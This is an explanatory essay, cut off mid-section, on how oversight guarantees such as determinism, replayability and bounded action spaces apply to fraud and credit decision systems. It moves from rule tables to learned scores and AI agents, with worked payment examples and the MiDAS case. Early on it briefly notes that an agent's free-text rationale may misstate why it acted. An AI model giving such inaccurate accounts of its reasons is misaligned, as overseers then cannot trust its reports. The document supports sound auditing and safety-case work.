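# How oversight guarantees degrade as decision systems move from fixed rules to agents

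## The systems, the four guarantees and the safety case

An automated decision system is software that decides individual cases with little or no human involvement. Lenders use these systems to accept or refuse credit applications, payment firms to stop fraud, and online platforms to take down posts that break their rules. Older systems apply rules that people wrote. Firms have since added statistical scores, live data, language models and, most recently, AI agents that work out their own steps.

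Somebody has to answer for these decisions, and an auditor, a regulator or sometimes a court has to check the answer. Those checks were developed for older software and relied on how it behaved. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that financial oversight depends on three assumptions: the logic behind a decision exists in writing; the state of the system is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day; and a validated version does the same thing on the same inputs until somebody deliberately replaces it. They argue that an agent built on a language model breaks all three. Its free-text rationale may misstate why it acted, it keeps its own memory between sessions, and it may act differently on identical inputs. Its vendor can also change the underlying model.

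### Five designs

A *rule engine* applies rules written by people to structured inputs, which are fields such as an amount or a country code. A typical rule, in the format of Stripe's *Rules reference*, blocks a payment if its amount exceeds $1,000. Anyone who has the rules and the inputs can work out the decision by hand.

A *learned score* is a number produced by a model fitted to past cases, such as a probability of default or fraud. The score alone is not a decision. In a *hybrid system*, written rules turn the score and other facts into a decision. For example, merchants using Radar, the fraud product of the payment company Stripe, write rules that combine a risk score with facts like the payment amount. The risk score in Stripe's *Supported attributes* runs from 0 to 100. By default, 65 or above counts as elevated and 75 or above as highest.

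A *streaming system* decides each case as it arrives, using quantities, such as the number of times a customer has tried to pay in the past hour, that are continually updated from live events.

In the fourth design, a language model takes a case and a policy written in ordinary prose, and returns a classification. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models for this job. The developer supplies the policy when the model classifies a case, so a moderation team can change what the system does by editing the policy.

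In an *agent*, a language model chooses its own sequence of steps and acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call, such as looking up a customer or blocking a card. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its tools and permissions determine its action-space, the range of actions it can take. Autonomy is how freely it decides how to reach a goal. An agent that plans its investigation freely but can only read records has a lot of autonomy, but its action-space doesn't include moving money.

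Real systems combine some of the five designs and skip others, so the designs don't form a neat scale of increasing risk. Stripe's rules can refer to a fixed amount, a learned score and an hourly count, so one product is an example of three designs. *Advanced Flink Application Patterns Vol.1* (Fedulov, 2020) builds a fraud detector with no learned score. It runs hand-written rules on a live stream of transactions, and one rule raises an alert when payments from one payer to one beneficiary pass a million dollars within a week. According to IMDA, most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

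A more automated system can produce more evidence than a less automated one. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, rated four architectures on how many of six kinds of evidence each produces by construction. Rules alone scored five, rules plus a learned model three, a learned model with a human reviewer one, and systems of several cooperating agents zero. Rules plus a model scored higher than a model with a reviewer because the rules provide explicit thresholds and escalation triggers. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not experimental results, but they suggest that putting rules around a model can restore some of the evidence lost by using the model.

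Regulators divide these systems in yet another way. Model-risk guidance from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. This definition covers the learned score but excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it considers too new. A bank that replaces its rule engine with an agent is therefore outside the guidance both before and after the change.

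### The payment check

A fictional payment firm illustrates the guarantees. It checks four facts about every card payment before sending it on.

| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Amount | under $50; $50 to $499.99; $500 to $1,999.99; $2,000 to $10,000 |
| Country group of the card | home; partner; higher-risk |
| Age of the account | under 30 days; 30 days to under a year; a year or more |
| Device | known; new |

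The firm refuses payments above $10,000 before they reach the check. That leaves 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 cases, and each ends in one of three outcomes: approve, review or decline. In the base version, a rule engine tries these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. Decline if the amount is $500 or more, the card comes from a higher-risk country and the device is new.
2. Review if the amount is $2,000 or more.
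3. Review if the account is under 30 days old and the device is new.
4. Approve everything else.

The rules decline 6 of the 72 cases, send 23 to review and approve 43.

"Review" here means that the payment waits until a person decides. Real systems may use the word differently. When a payment matches a review rule at Stripe, the company still processes it and charges the customer, and the merchant can review it afterwards.

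### Four guarantees

We can write a decision as d = f(x, v), where x is the recorded input, v is the version of the system and d is the outcome. The version has to include everything that could change the outcome if edited: the rules, the thresholds, the code that sorts amounts into bands, and the weights of any model. It also has to include the order of the rules. Stripe, for example, tries allow rules before block rules. In its own example, an allow rule lets through a $1,500 payment within the US at normal risk, even though a block rule covers everything over $1,000. If the order were reversed, Stripe would reject the same payment.

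*Determinism* means that the same x and v always give the same d. It fails when something else, u, also affects the decision, so that d = f(x, v, u). This u might be a random draw inside a language model, the time on a server clock, or an unrecorded running count. An engineer can either remove u's influence or record u as part of x, which is why the definition specifies *recorded* input. For example, a streaming system can look erratic to someone who sees only the payment details but prove deterministic once the record also includes the hourly count.

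A system has to behave exactly the same way each time. One that approves a given payment nine times in ten, both today and tomorrow, behaves the same way "in distribution", but a customer could still get two different answers. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) replays agents' recorded proposals through many different contracts and budgets. It rejects the weaker standard for that purpose, because leftover randomness would contaminate every comparison, and requires bit-for-bit agreement instead. It also requires that two logically equal states be stored as the same string of bytes, so that a difference in formatting doesn't look like a difference in substance.

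Repeated trials can disprove determinism but cannot prove it. Khatchadourian (2026) gives the arithmetic in *Replayable Financial Agents*. Suppose a system returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, or 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. So a system that returns a different label one time in ten will usually pass a three-run test. To establish determinism, someone has to examine how the system works and account for every possible u.

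*Replayability* means that somebody can reproduce a past decision from what the firm stored about it. For a deterministic system, this also requires that the firm kept x, and kept v in a form that still runs. A rule engine whose owner overwrites the old rules at every change is deterministic but not replayable. If a customer disputes a refusal from last March, nobody can show that it followed the rules in force then. The firm needs a *decision record* for each case, containing the inputs, the versions, the rules or scores behind the decision, the outcome, the authority for it and the time.

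A past run can also be recoverable when the system is not deterministic. If a firm stores u, for instance every response a language model gave during a case, a reviewer can step through the stored run with no new model calls. This *playback* recovers what happened even if the model would answer differently today. Testing determinism requires a *re-run*, which executes the system again on the stored case with new model calls.

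A policy is *enumerable* if somebody can list and check every distinguishable case and its outcome. Cases that the policy treats alike count as one. Amounts up to $10,000 can take a million different values in cents, but the payment check treats $60 and $400 alike, so four bands are enough. The code that assigns amounts to bands needs its own test, especially at the edges, such as whether $500.00 belongs in the second band or the third. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so twenty more would turn 72 cases into about 75 million. A computer could still run them all, but no committee would read the result, so it helps to say whether a policy is enumerable for a machine or for a person.

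A *bounded action space* is a known, limited set of things the system can do, so that the worst harm can be calculated. The payment check has three outcomes, but calculating the worst harm also requires the $10,000 ceiling on each payment. If the check approves at most n payments a day, fraud can cost at most n × $10,000 a day, which for 5,000 payments is $50 million. That bound is correct but of little use, and a daily limit on the total value approved would protect the firm far more than another rule would. Wrong refusals need a separate calculation because they harm the customer rather than the firm.

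For agents, the bound has to come from outside the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the language model can only propose actions from a finite list, and a separate deterministic check allows or denies each one using facts such as identity and session. If the check works and nothing bypasses it, no text the model produces can cause a forbidden action. The model may still propose bad actions, and a permitted action may be the wrong one for the case. Some agents have no such list. IMDA points to those whose main tool is a computer with a browser, which can do anything a person could by clicking and typing.

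None of the four guarantees implies the others. For example, a check that picks one of three outcomes at random has a bounded action space but isn't deterministic. A neural network with frozen weights can return the same score every time it gets the same input, even though nobody could write out its policy case by case.

None of the four guarantees makes a decision good. A guarantee is a property that someone can show the system has, and a rule engine can repeat a bad decision for years with all four intact. Solozobov gives the case of a payment that scores 0.72, just under a review threshold of 0.75, goes through, and proves to be fraud. Replaying the decision gives the same score and the same pass. Different evidence is needed to judge whether the model should have scored the payment higher, or whether 0.75 was the right threshold for that kind of payment. Conversely, a less predictable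 system might well catch more fraud than the four rules above but leave its owner with much less to show an auditor.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Aviation, car making and healthcare have since adopted them. AI developers are newer to them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

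*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

For example, the claim might be that the payment check never approves a payment of $500 or more from a higher-risk country on a new device. The evidence is a printout of all 72 cases, in which the six matching cases all end in "decline". The argument is that the printout covers every case the check can tell apart, that the check is deterministic and so will give the same results tomorrow, and that the printout came from the version now running. Each step of the argument relies on a guarantee or a fact about how the firm releases software, and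 without these steps the printout would not support the claim.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for resting its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a form filled in to approve a decision already made. They recommend starting the case when development begins and maintaining it until the system is retired. They compare this to aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air.

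Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases are difficult for AI because classical ones relied on predictable behavior. The same inputs produced the same outputs, and the case needed no revision until the design changed. When an outside supplier can update the model, v may change without the system's owner doing anything.

A safety case for a decision system can draw on six main arguments, and a design change may invalidate one without affecting another.

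| Argument | What a reviewer does with the payment check | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the policy | Reads the four rules and judges whether they make sense | Rules that a person can read, and that match the running version |
| Exhaustive checking | Runs all 72 cases and compares each outcome with the intended one | Enumerable policy, determinism |
| Re-running past decisions | Runs last month's payments again and looks for mismatches | Determinism, replayability |
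| Statistical testing | Estimates the error rate from a sample of payments whose true status is known | Future payments that resemble the sample, and an unchanged version |
| Limited actions | Calculates the loss if every decision were wrong | Bounded action space |
| Human review | Measures how many errors staff catch among the payments on hold | Reviewers with the time, information and authority to overrule the check |

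Statistical testing needs none of the four guarantees in full. Unlike inspection, it doesn't need rules that a person can read, so it is the natural fallback when the other arguments weaken. However, it supports a different kind of claim. If 3,000 randomly chosen approvals contain no fraud, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one approval in a thousand is fraudulent. The printout of 72 cases justifies saying "never" for the claim it covers, which no sample can do, however large.

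## Fixed rules: how to establish the guarantees

A rule engine can have all four guarantees, but its owner has to establish them. The owner makes the policy enumerable by writing the rules as a table, checking that every case has a rule, finding the rules that overlap and settling which one wins. Giving every release a version and logging the inputs makes past decisions replayable.

### Writing the rules as a table

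A *decision table* has a column for each input, a column for the outcome and a row for each rule. A dash means any value matches. Suppose an engineer at the payment firm rewrites the four ordered rules in this form. The rows should work in any order, so the engineer must replace "approve everything else" with rows that state when to approve. The engineer's draft contains two mistakes.

| Row | Amount | Country group | Account age | Device | Outcome | Cases |
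|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 or more | higher-risk | – | new | decline | 6 |
| 2 | $2,000 or more | – | – | – | review | 18 |
| 3 | under $500 | – | under 30 days | new | review | 6 |
| 4 | $500 to $1,999.99 | home or partner | under 30 days | new | review | 2 |
| 5 | under $2,000 | – | – | known | approve | 27 |
| 6 | under $500 | – | 30 days or more | new | approve | 12 |

The last column adds up to 71 because four of the 72 cases have no row and three have two. Even a total of 72 would not prove that each case has exactly one row, because a gap and an overlap of the same size cancel out. To check this, a program has to go through the 72 cases and count the rows that fit each one.

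The gap is a payment of $500 to $1,999.99 from a home or partner country, on a new device, from an account at least 30 days old. The original rules approve it. The overlap is a payment of $2,000 or more from a higher-risk country on a new device. Row 1 declines it and row 2 sends it to review.

### Deciding which rule wins

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard for writing such tables. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, first published it in 2015. In OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), every table has a *hit policy*, which determines what happens when several rows fit. Four of the seven policies return a single outcome.

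| Hit policy | What it allows | Result for the overlap in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | At most one row may fit | The table breaks the standard |
| Any | Several rows may fit if their outcomes agree | Undefined, because the outcomes differ |
| Priority | The outcome highest on a stated list wins | Decline, if the list puts decline first |
| First | The first row that fits wins | Decline, or review if someone swaps rows 1 and 2 |

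The other three policies return several outcomes. One of them, Collect, may list the outcomes in any order. If the payment software takes the first item on that list, it could decline a payment on one run and send it to review on the next, with no change to the table.

The original payment check uses the First hit policy. OMG acknowledges that this policy is common but advises against it, because each row's meaning depends on the rows above it and people find such tables hard to check. The Priority policy avoids this problem, but not every product offers it. *Decision table hit policy*, from Camunda's manual for its DMN engine, lists five of the seven policies, but not Priority.

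The firm therefore chooses Unique and removes the overlap. It limits row 2 to home and partner countries, which leaves that row with 12 cases. It then adds one row to review the 3 cases of $2,000 or more from a higher-risk country on a known device, and another to approve the 4 cases in the gap. The eight rows now cover 6 + 12 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 27 + 12 + 4 = 72 cases. Since no two rows overlap, this total does prove that every case has a row.

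The firm needs to do this before release. Under the Unique policy, the software described in Sitecore's *Applying a hit policy to a decision table* makes all the rules fail if more than one matches, so the firm might not discover an overlap until it processes a customer's payment. If no rule matches, DMN returns the table's default outcome, or an empty value if the table has no default. If the value is empty, the software that requested it determines what happens to the payment.

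The original four rules always give an answer because rule 4 covers any remaining case, which is convenient but hides omissions. If the firm adds a fourth country group, "unclassified", for cards it can't place, it creates 24 new cases. The four rules approve 15 of them, although nobody has considered any of the 24. The eight-row table has no row for 9 of the new cases, and the checking program reports them. Rows with a dash in the country column still decide the other 15, so whoever adds a value to a column should reread every row with a dash there.

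### Checking larger tables by machine

A computer can run 72 cases one by one, but a table that uses raw incomes and amounts has too many cases for that, so checkers compare the rules with each other instead. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) treats each column as a dimension and each rule as a box. With two columns, amount and account age, a rule for payments of $500 to $2,000 from accounts under 30 days old is a rectangle. Two rules overlap if their boxes do, and a gap is any part of the space outside every box.

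To find overlaps, their program sweeps a line along the first dimension and stops wherever a box begins or ends. At each stop, it takes the boxes that touch the line and sweeps those along the second dimension, and so on. Boxes that are still together after the last sweep overlap in every dimension.

They tried this on nine tables derived from about 236,000 loans on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending marketplace. Each table had roughly 500 to 1,500 rules and three to seven columns. They stretched a tenth of the rules to create overlaps and shrank a tenth to create gaps. The slowest search took about 31 seconds on one processor core, which is fast enough to run the check at every release.

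The length of the report may be a problem. On the largest three-column table, their method listed 812 sets of overlapping rules. They also imitated the method of Signavio, a commercial editor, which lists the same overlap several times. It produced 23,115 entries, too many for anyone to read.

The paper also defines a *masked* rule, which can never fire because a higher-priority rule fits every case it fits. Suppose a manager at the payment firm adds a rule above the original four that sends a payment to review if the card comes from a higher-risk country and the device is new. Rule 1 then never fires, and its six declines become reviews. Rule 1 is still in the file, so someone who reads the rules one at a time would think the firm still declines those payments.

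A table can pass all these checks and still receive a wrong value from the step before it. *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (2025) addresses this by translating each table into a Boolean formula, so that software can verify the whole business process that contains it.

None of these methods checks whether the outcomes are the ones the firm wants. To check that, someone has to write down the intended outcome of each case without looking at the table, and a program has to compare those outcomes with the table's. The same program can compare the old and new rules before a release. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to evaluate decision models generated from legal text. It selects models with at most ten yes-or-no inputs (at most 1,024 combinations), runs every combination through the generated model and a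 reference model, and reports the proportion of matching decisions.

A proportion is useful for research but too coarse for approving a release. If someone swaps rules 1 and 2 of the original payment check, the two versions agree on 69 of the 72 cases, or 96%. Whoever approves the change needs to see the other three, which are the largest payments from higher-risk countries on new devices.

### Versions and records

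For each payment, the firm should log the raw amount, the account's opening date, the country group and device status that its lookups returned, the version of the table and the row that matched. If it logged only the amount band, nobody could later detect a banding error. DMN also allows notes on each row that don't affect the outcome, which are a good place to record the reason for a rule and who approved it.

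Ordinary logs don't show whether someone has altered them, so rule engines get only partial credit for one of Solozobov's six kinds of evidence. Sequence numbers would expose a deleted record, and a hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, would expose an edited record. Both need extra logging that the rules don't provide.

To test the records, the firm re-runs a sample of stored payments, each on the version of the rules that decided it. If a result differs from the original decision, something that affected that decision is missing from the record.

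### How a rule engine loses determinism

**Rule order.** A rule engine may load its rules from a database that returns them in no fixed order. To test whether order affects the answers, an engineer shuffles the rules and runs all 72 cases again. The eight-row table gives the same answers in any order, but the original four rules don't, so the firm has to store their order as part of the version.

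**Outside lookups.** A DMN table can call functions in other software. OMG recommends that these functions be deterministic but doesn't require it. When such a function fails, DMN substitutes an empty value, which may be worse than an error message. For example, the original rules decline a $1,500 payment from a higher-risk country on a new device. If the device lookup fails and the engine treats the empty value as "not new", rules 1 and 3 no longer apply and rule 4 approves the payment. The firm can find such cases by adding "missing" as a possible value for country, age and device, then deciding what should happen in each of the resulting 192 cases, up from 72.

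A slow lookup can also change the outcome. Wijngaard's *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input* explains that when an engine runs before all its inputs have arrived, a lower rule may match while a higher one still lacks data. For example, if the device status that would trigger the decline has not yet arrived, a $3,000 payment from a higher-risk country would go to review under rule 2. Late and stale data are a much bigger problem in streaming systems. In a rule engine, an engineer can detect a lookup's influence by re-running a payment first with the recorded result and then with a live one. If only the second run differs from the original decision, the lookup result has changed.

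**Clock time.** A customer with a 29-day-old account makes a $100 payment on a new device, and the check sends it to review. If an auditor re-runs the payment a week later and the engine calculates the account's age from the current date, the check approves it. OMG warns that DMN's functions for the current date and time aren't deterministic, and suggests keeping them in a separate part of the model, where testers can replace them with fixed values. An engineer can test for this fault by re-running stored payments with the clock set a year ahead. Time zones need a test too. Without a default time zone, two servers might calculate different ages for the same account, one 29 days and the other 30, and OMG's list of open issues includes a request for a default.

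Random numbers are a more surprising source of variation. In an April 2026 entry on the same list, Falko Menge of Camunda asked OMG to standardise a function that returns them, because many vendors had already added one. An engineer can search the rules for calls to such a function.

The DMN standard doesn't define what should happen when a rule compares a number with a piece of text. In September 2026 Octavian Patrascoiu of Goldman Sachs asked whether an engine should skip the rule or abandon the whole table. Until OMG answers, two engines could both follow the standard and decide the same case differently. The firm should therefore treat an engine upgrade as a new version, even if nobody has changed the rules, and run every case through the new engine before switching.

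**Live rule changes.** New rules take time to reach every server, and meanwhile two identical payments can get different outcomes. Each server should record which version of the rules it used for each decision, because inferring the version from the time of the decision will give the wrong answer for some payments made during the rollout. After each release, the firm can group decisions by recorded version and look for servers that are still using the old rules.

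### Sigma: pure functions and changing data

Facebook's anti-spam engine, Sigma, shows how much of this a programming language can take care of. Sigma ran a set of rules, called policies, on every interaction on Facebook, from posting an update to clicking "like", to block spam, phishing and links to malware. Facebook reported that after a two-year redesign, Sigma was handling more than a million requests a second. No committee could have listed all the cases in the code, which ran to hundreds of thousands of lines of the language Haskell, according to *Fighting Spam with Haskell* (Marlow, 2015).

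Haskell is purely functional, meaning that a function's result depends only on its inputs and running it changes nothing else. Facebook chose it partly so that policies couldn't accidentally interfere with one another and engineers could test each one in isolation. In an ordinary language, a policy might change a shared value that another policy reads, so both could pass their tests separately but fail when run together. Facebook also rejected code that failed the language's type checks, which catch mistakes such as comparing a number with text.

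Engineers could change the policies within minutes while Sigma was running. Requests were short, so Sigma let those in progress finish on the old code and ran new ones on the new code. Each decision therefore used one version of the policies, although two identical posts made a moment apart could still be checked against different versions.

Replaying a decision was harder because policies typically fetched data from other Facebook systems, and those data kept changing. A policy would give the same answer if it received the same data, so Facebook would have needed the data the policy had fetched at the time. Facebook's account describes testing policies against live production data. Engineers can use such tests to find current spam, but not to establish why Sigma removed a post last month.

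The account mentions only policies that engineers wrote. If a policy had also used a learned score, the firm would have had to store the score as another input and keep the model that produced it as part of the version.

### Procedural regularity

A firm that has done all this can show a customer that it followed its own rules. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this *procedural regularity*, meaning that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. The firm has to prove that the rules existed before the case and that it applied them to this case as it did to the others.

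The payment firm can prove both without publishing its rules, which fraudsters could exploit. On the day of a release, it gives an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table. If a customer later disputes a decision, the auditor checks that the stored table matches the fingerprint and re-runs the payment. Kroll and colleagues argue that technical tools can demonstrate compliance in this way without revealing how a decision was reached. In a 2016 summary, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, they recommend that overseers look for *invariants*, facts about a system that hold whatever the input. The earlier safety-case claim about payments from higher-risk countries on new devices is an invariant.

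In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that such tools can't prevent discriminatory outcomes by themselves, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than the code. For example, if the payment firm chose its "higher-risk" countries from a biased history of fraud investigations, the table would apply that bias consistently to everyone. Procedural regularity is still worth having because it rules out favouritism and rules made up after the event.

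### MiDAS: fixed rules that were wrong

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. In many cases no person was involved. Government Technology reported that the state charged many of the accused tens of thousands of dollars and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all 62,784 findings from this period that people hadn't appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

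| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to roughly 44,000 reversed findings. The 93% error rate in early reports came from the first 22,427 computer-only cases that the state reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017).

One rule caused much of the damage. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the agency would count $500 in wages for each of the 13 weeks. The claimant would then appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in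 reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, reports that averaging accounted for 72% of 6,872 reversals.

No table check would have found this fault, because the rule gives an answer for every wage total, and a re-run would repeat the false accusation exactly. A quarterly total can be the same for a person who hid wages and a person who earned them honestly before losing a job. The rule treats both as one case, so no outcome could be right for both. Intent raised a similar problem, because an overpayment alone can't show whether the person meant to commit fraud. In most of the reversals across the whole review, the agency found that people had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud.

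Defenders of fixed rules can argue, with some truth, that the rules made the error provable and correctable. Once the agency knew that averaging was at fault, it could reverse the findings that depended on averaging, except where an employer supplied weekly figures. It also set out to refund more than $20.8 million. If the accusations had been based on a learned score, the agency could not have traced the error to a single rule.

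But the correction took a long time. The review ended two years after the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone, and staff had to seek out facts that MiDAS never had, often from reluctant employers. It took a settlement, which a federal judge approved in January 2017, to get the state to agree to halt collections until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press reported. MiDAS may have applied its rules consistently, but the public couldn't inspect them, so it's hard to call them announced. Government Technology found that officials refused to explain how MiDAS made false accusations, and would neither confirm nor deny a fault in transferring data from the old mainframe.

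The agency could have found the problem much earlier by checking a few accusations against weekly pay records and asking the claimants for their side. At an 85% reversal rate, the chance that five randomly chosen findings would all stand is 0.15^5, or less than one in 10,000.

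## Adding a learned score: credit decisions

Michigan's averaging rule went wrong because it used only a quarterly wage total. A learned score can use many more facts. A lender's model estimates an applicant's chance of default from *features* such as income, debts and missed payments. More features let the model distinguish more cases, which makes it useful but also means that nobody can list all the cases any more.

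The payment firm adds a model that uses 40 features to give each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. It keeps the eight-row table and adds one rule: a payment that the table would approve goes to review if its score is 0.75 or more. The firm freezes the model between releases.

### What survives

The new rule depends only on whether the score is below 0.75, so it doubles the number of cases from 72 to 144. A program can still run them all. The rules decline 12, send 89 to review and approve 43.

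The check still never approves a payment of $500 or more from a higher-risk country on a new device. The firm can prove this without looking inside the model, because the new rule can only move a payment from "approve" to "review". If the firm had let a low score override a decline, the claim would depend on how the model scores each of those payments. However, the one-way rule means the firm loses its "always approve" claims. The old table always approved a $40 payment from a home country on a known device, but now a high score can send it to review.

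The action space is still bounded, since the score adds no new outcome. If a fault in the model gave every payment a score of 0.9, the check would approve nothing and business would stop, but the check would still take only actions on the list. A lender that uses a score to set credit limits needs a maximum limit, for the same reason the payment check needs its $10,000 ceiling.

A frozen model is a fixed formula, so it is normally deterministic. However, computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two servers split up the sum differently, one may calculate 0.75 and send a payment to review while the other calculates 0.7499999 and approves it. Rounding scores to two decimals only moves the problem to values around 0.745. Using whole-number points or making every server add in the same order prevents it. To test for it,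 an engineer re-runs a month of stored payments on each type of server and compares the scores.

Replaying a decision requires more storage than before. One of the 40 features might be the number of refused payments on the card in the past 90 days, which could be different next week. Solozobov says a record should hold, besides the inputs, the versions of the model and of the code that calculates the features, any processing before and after the model runs, and the score. His record format also includes a hash of the feature values, but nobody can recover the values from a hash, so the firm has to store the values too.

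The firm can no longer enumerate every case. With 10 bands for each of 40 features, the model can distinguish 10^40 cases, and a computer that ran a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to finish.

### Proofs that remain possible

Some models let us prove things about all 10^40 cases without running the model on each one. The easiest to prove things about is a points-based scorecard, which gives points for the band each feature falls in and adds them up. It has only 400 numbers, few enough for a person to read.

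Suppose a lender wants to prove that more income never lowers the score, a property called *monotonicity*. For a scorecard, the proof takes nine comparisons, one between each income band and the next. The other 39 features contribute the same points on both sides of a comparison, so they cancel out. The lender can also prove that nobody with a recent bankruptcy can pass, by adding the bankruptcy points to the highest possible points for every other feature and checking that the total is below the pass mark.

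Many lenders and payment firms prefer a tree ensemble, a set of perhaps several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the features and ends in a number, and the score is the sum of those numbers. If every tree is monotonic in income, the sum is too. Common training software can keep each tree monotonic by rejecting any question that would give the higher-income branch a worse value. A neural network can have the same guarantee if no weight on a path from income to the score is negative and the functions between the layers never decrease. An ensemble can be monotonic overall even if one of its trees isn't, so a model that fails the tree-by-tree check may still never penalise higher income.

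Other questions are much harder. For a tree ensemble, deciding whether any applicant with a bankruptcy can pass is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The reason is that an ensemble can represent a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no facts and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three named facts to have a certain value. A small tree can check each condition and output 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The outputs can add up to the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always find an ensemble's highest possible score quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly. The same argument works for neural networks.

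This limit applies to the worst case, and verification software succeeds on many real models, especially small ones. But if the software runs out of time, the lender has neither a proof nor a counterexample. It is therefore better to decide before training which properties matter and build them into the model than to check for them afterward.

A proof of monotonicity covers only changes to one feature with the others held fixed. A rise in income also changes the ratio of debt to income, so the lender has to check the two features together. The rules applied after the score can also undo monotonicity. For example, if a rule sends every applicant with an income above $300,000 for manual checks, earning more can delay a loan even though the score goes up.

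### What a clean sample shows

For everything that nobody can prove, the firm has to rely on sampling. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. If the firm checks n randomly chosen decisions, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

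| Cases checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So staff could spend weeks checking 3,000 cases and find no errors, and the system could still be making a thousand errors a day. Finding one error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n.

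The bound depends on several assumptions, and a reviewer should ask about each.

The sampled cases need to be random and independent. If 3,000 payments come from only 30 merchants, and fraud tends to hit a whole merchant at once, the sample provides much less information than 3,000 independent cases would. Fraudsters also deliberately look for the model's mistakes, so a rare error can become common.

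A model with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in a sample of 3,000 cases. If the firm tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The firm should therefore choose its model first and then test it on cases it didn't use to make that choice.

The bound applies to the average over all payments, so a claim about a particular group needs a sample from that group. If only 60 of the 3,000 payments come from higher-risk countries, the bound for that group is 3/60, or 5%.

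**A known outcome for every case** is the hardest assumption for a lender to meet. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

If a lender accepts 7,000 of 10,000 applications and 6,650 of those borrowers repay, 95% of the acceptances were right. But any number of the 3,000 refused applicants, from none to all, might have repaid. The share of all 10,000 decisions that were right could therefore be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, and checking more of the accepted loans won't narrow the range.

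Lenders often use reject inference, which estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid from the records of accepted applicants with similar features. This assumes that the two groups repay at similar rates, which data from accepted loans can't test. The only direct test is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. This costs money, because some of them will default, but the lender would learn more about its wrongful refusals from 300 small loans of this kind than from any number of loans to applicants the model accepts. The payment firm can check its decisions more easily, by asking customers whether the payments it stopped were genuine.

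### A score of 0.72 and a threshold of 0.75

Solozobov's example of a missed fraud can be applied to the payment check. A $1,500 payment from a home country, on a known device and an old account, scores 0.72. The table approves it and the score is below the threshold, but the payment turns out to be fraud. A re-run gives the same score and approval, and the firm still has to work out what to fix.

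The fault may be in the features. In another of Solozobov's examples, a transaction scores 0.62 because its data are out of date, when it should score 0.85. A re-run uses the same stored values and produces the same wrong score, so somebody has to compare those values with the source system.

If the features are right, the next thing to check is the model, which the firm can't judge from one case. It needs to compare scores with how often payments with similar scores turn out to be fraud, a comparison called *calibration*. A score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't have to mean a 72% chance of fraud. Suppose 4% of the firm's payments that scored between 0.70 and 0.75 last quarter were fraudulent.

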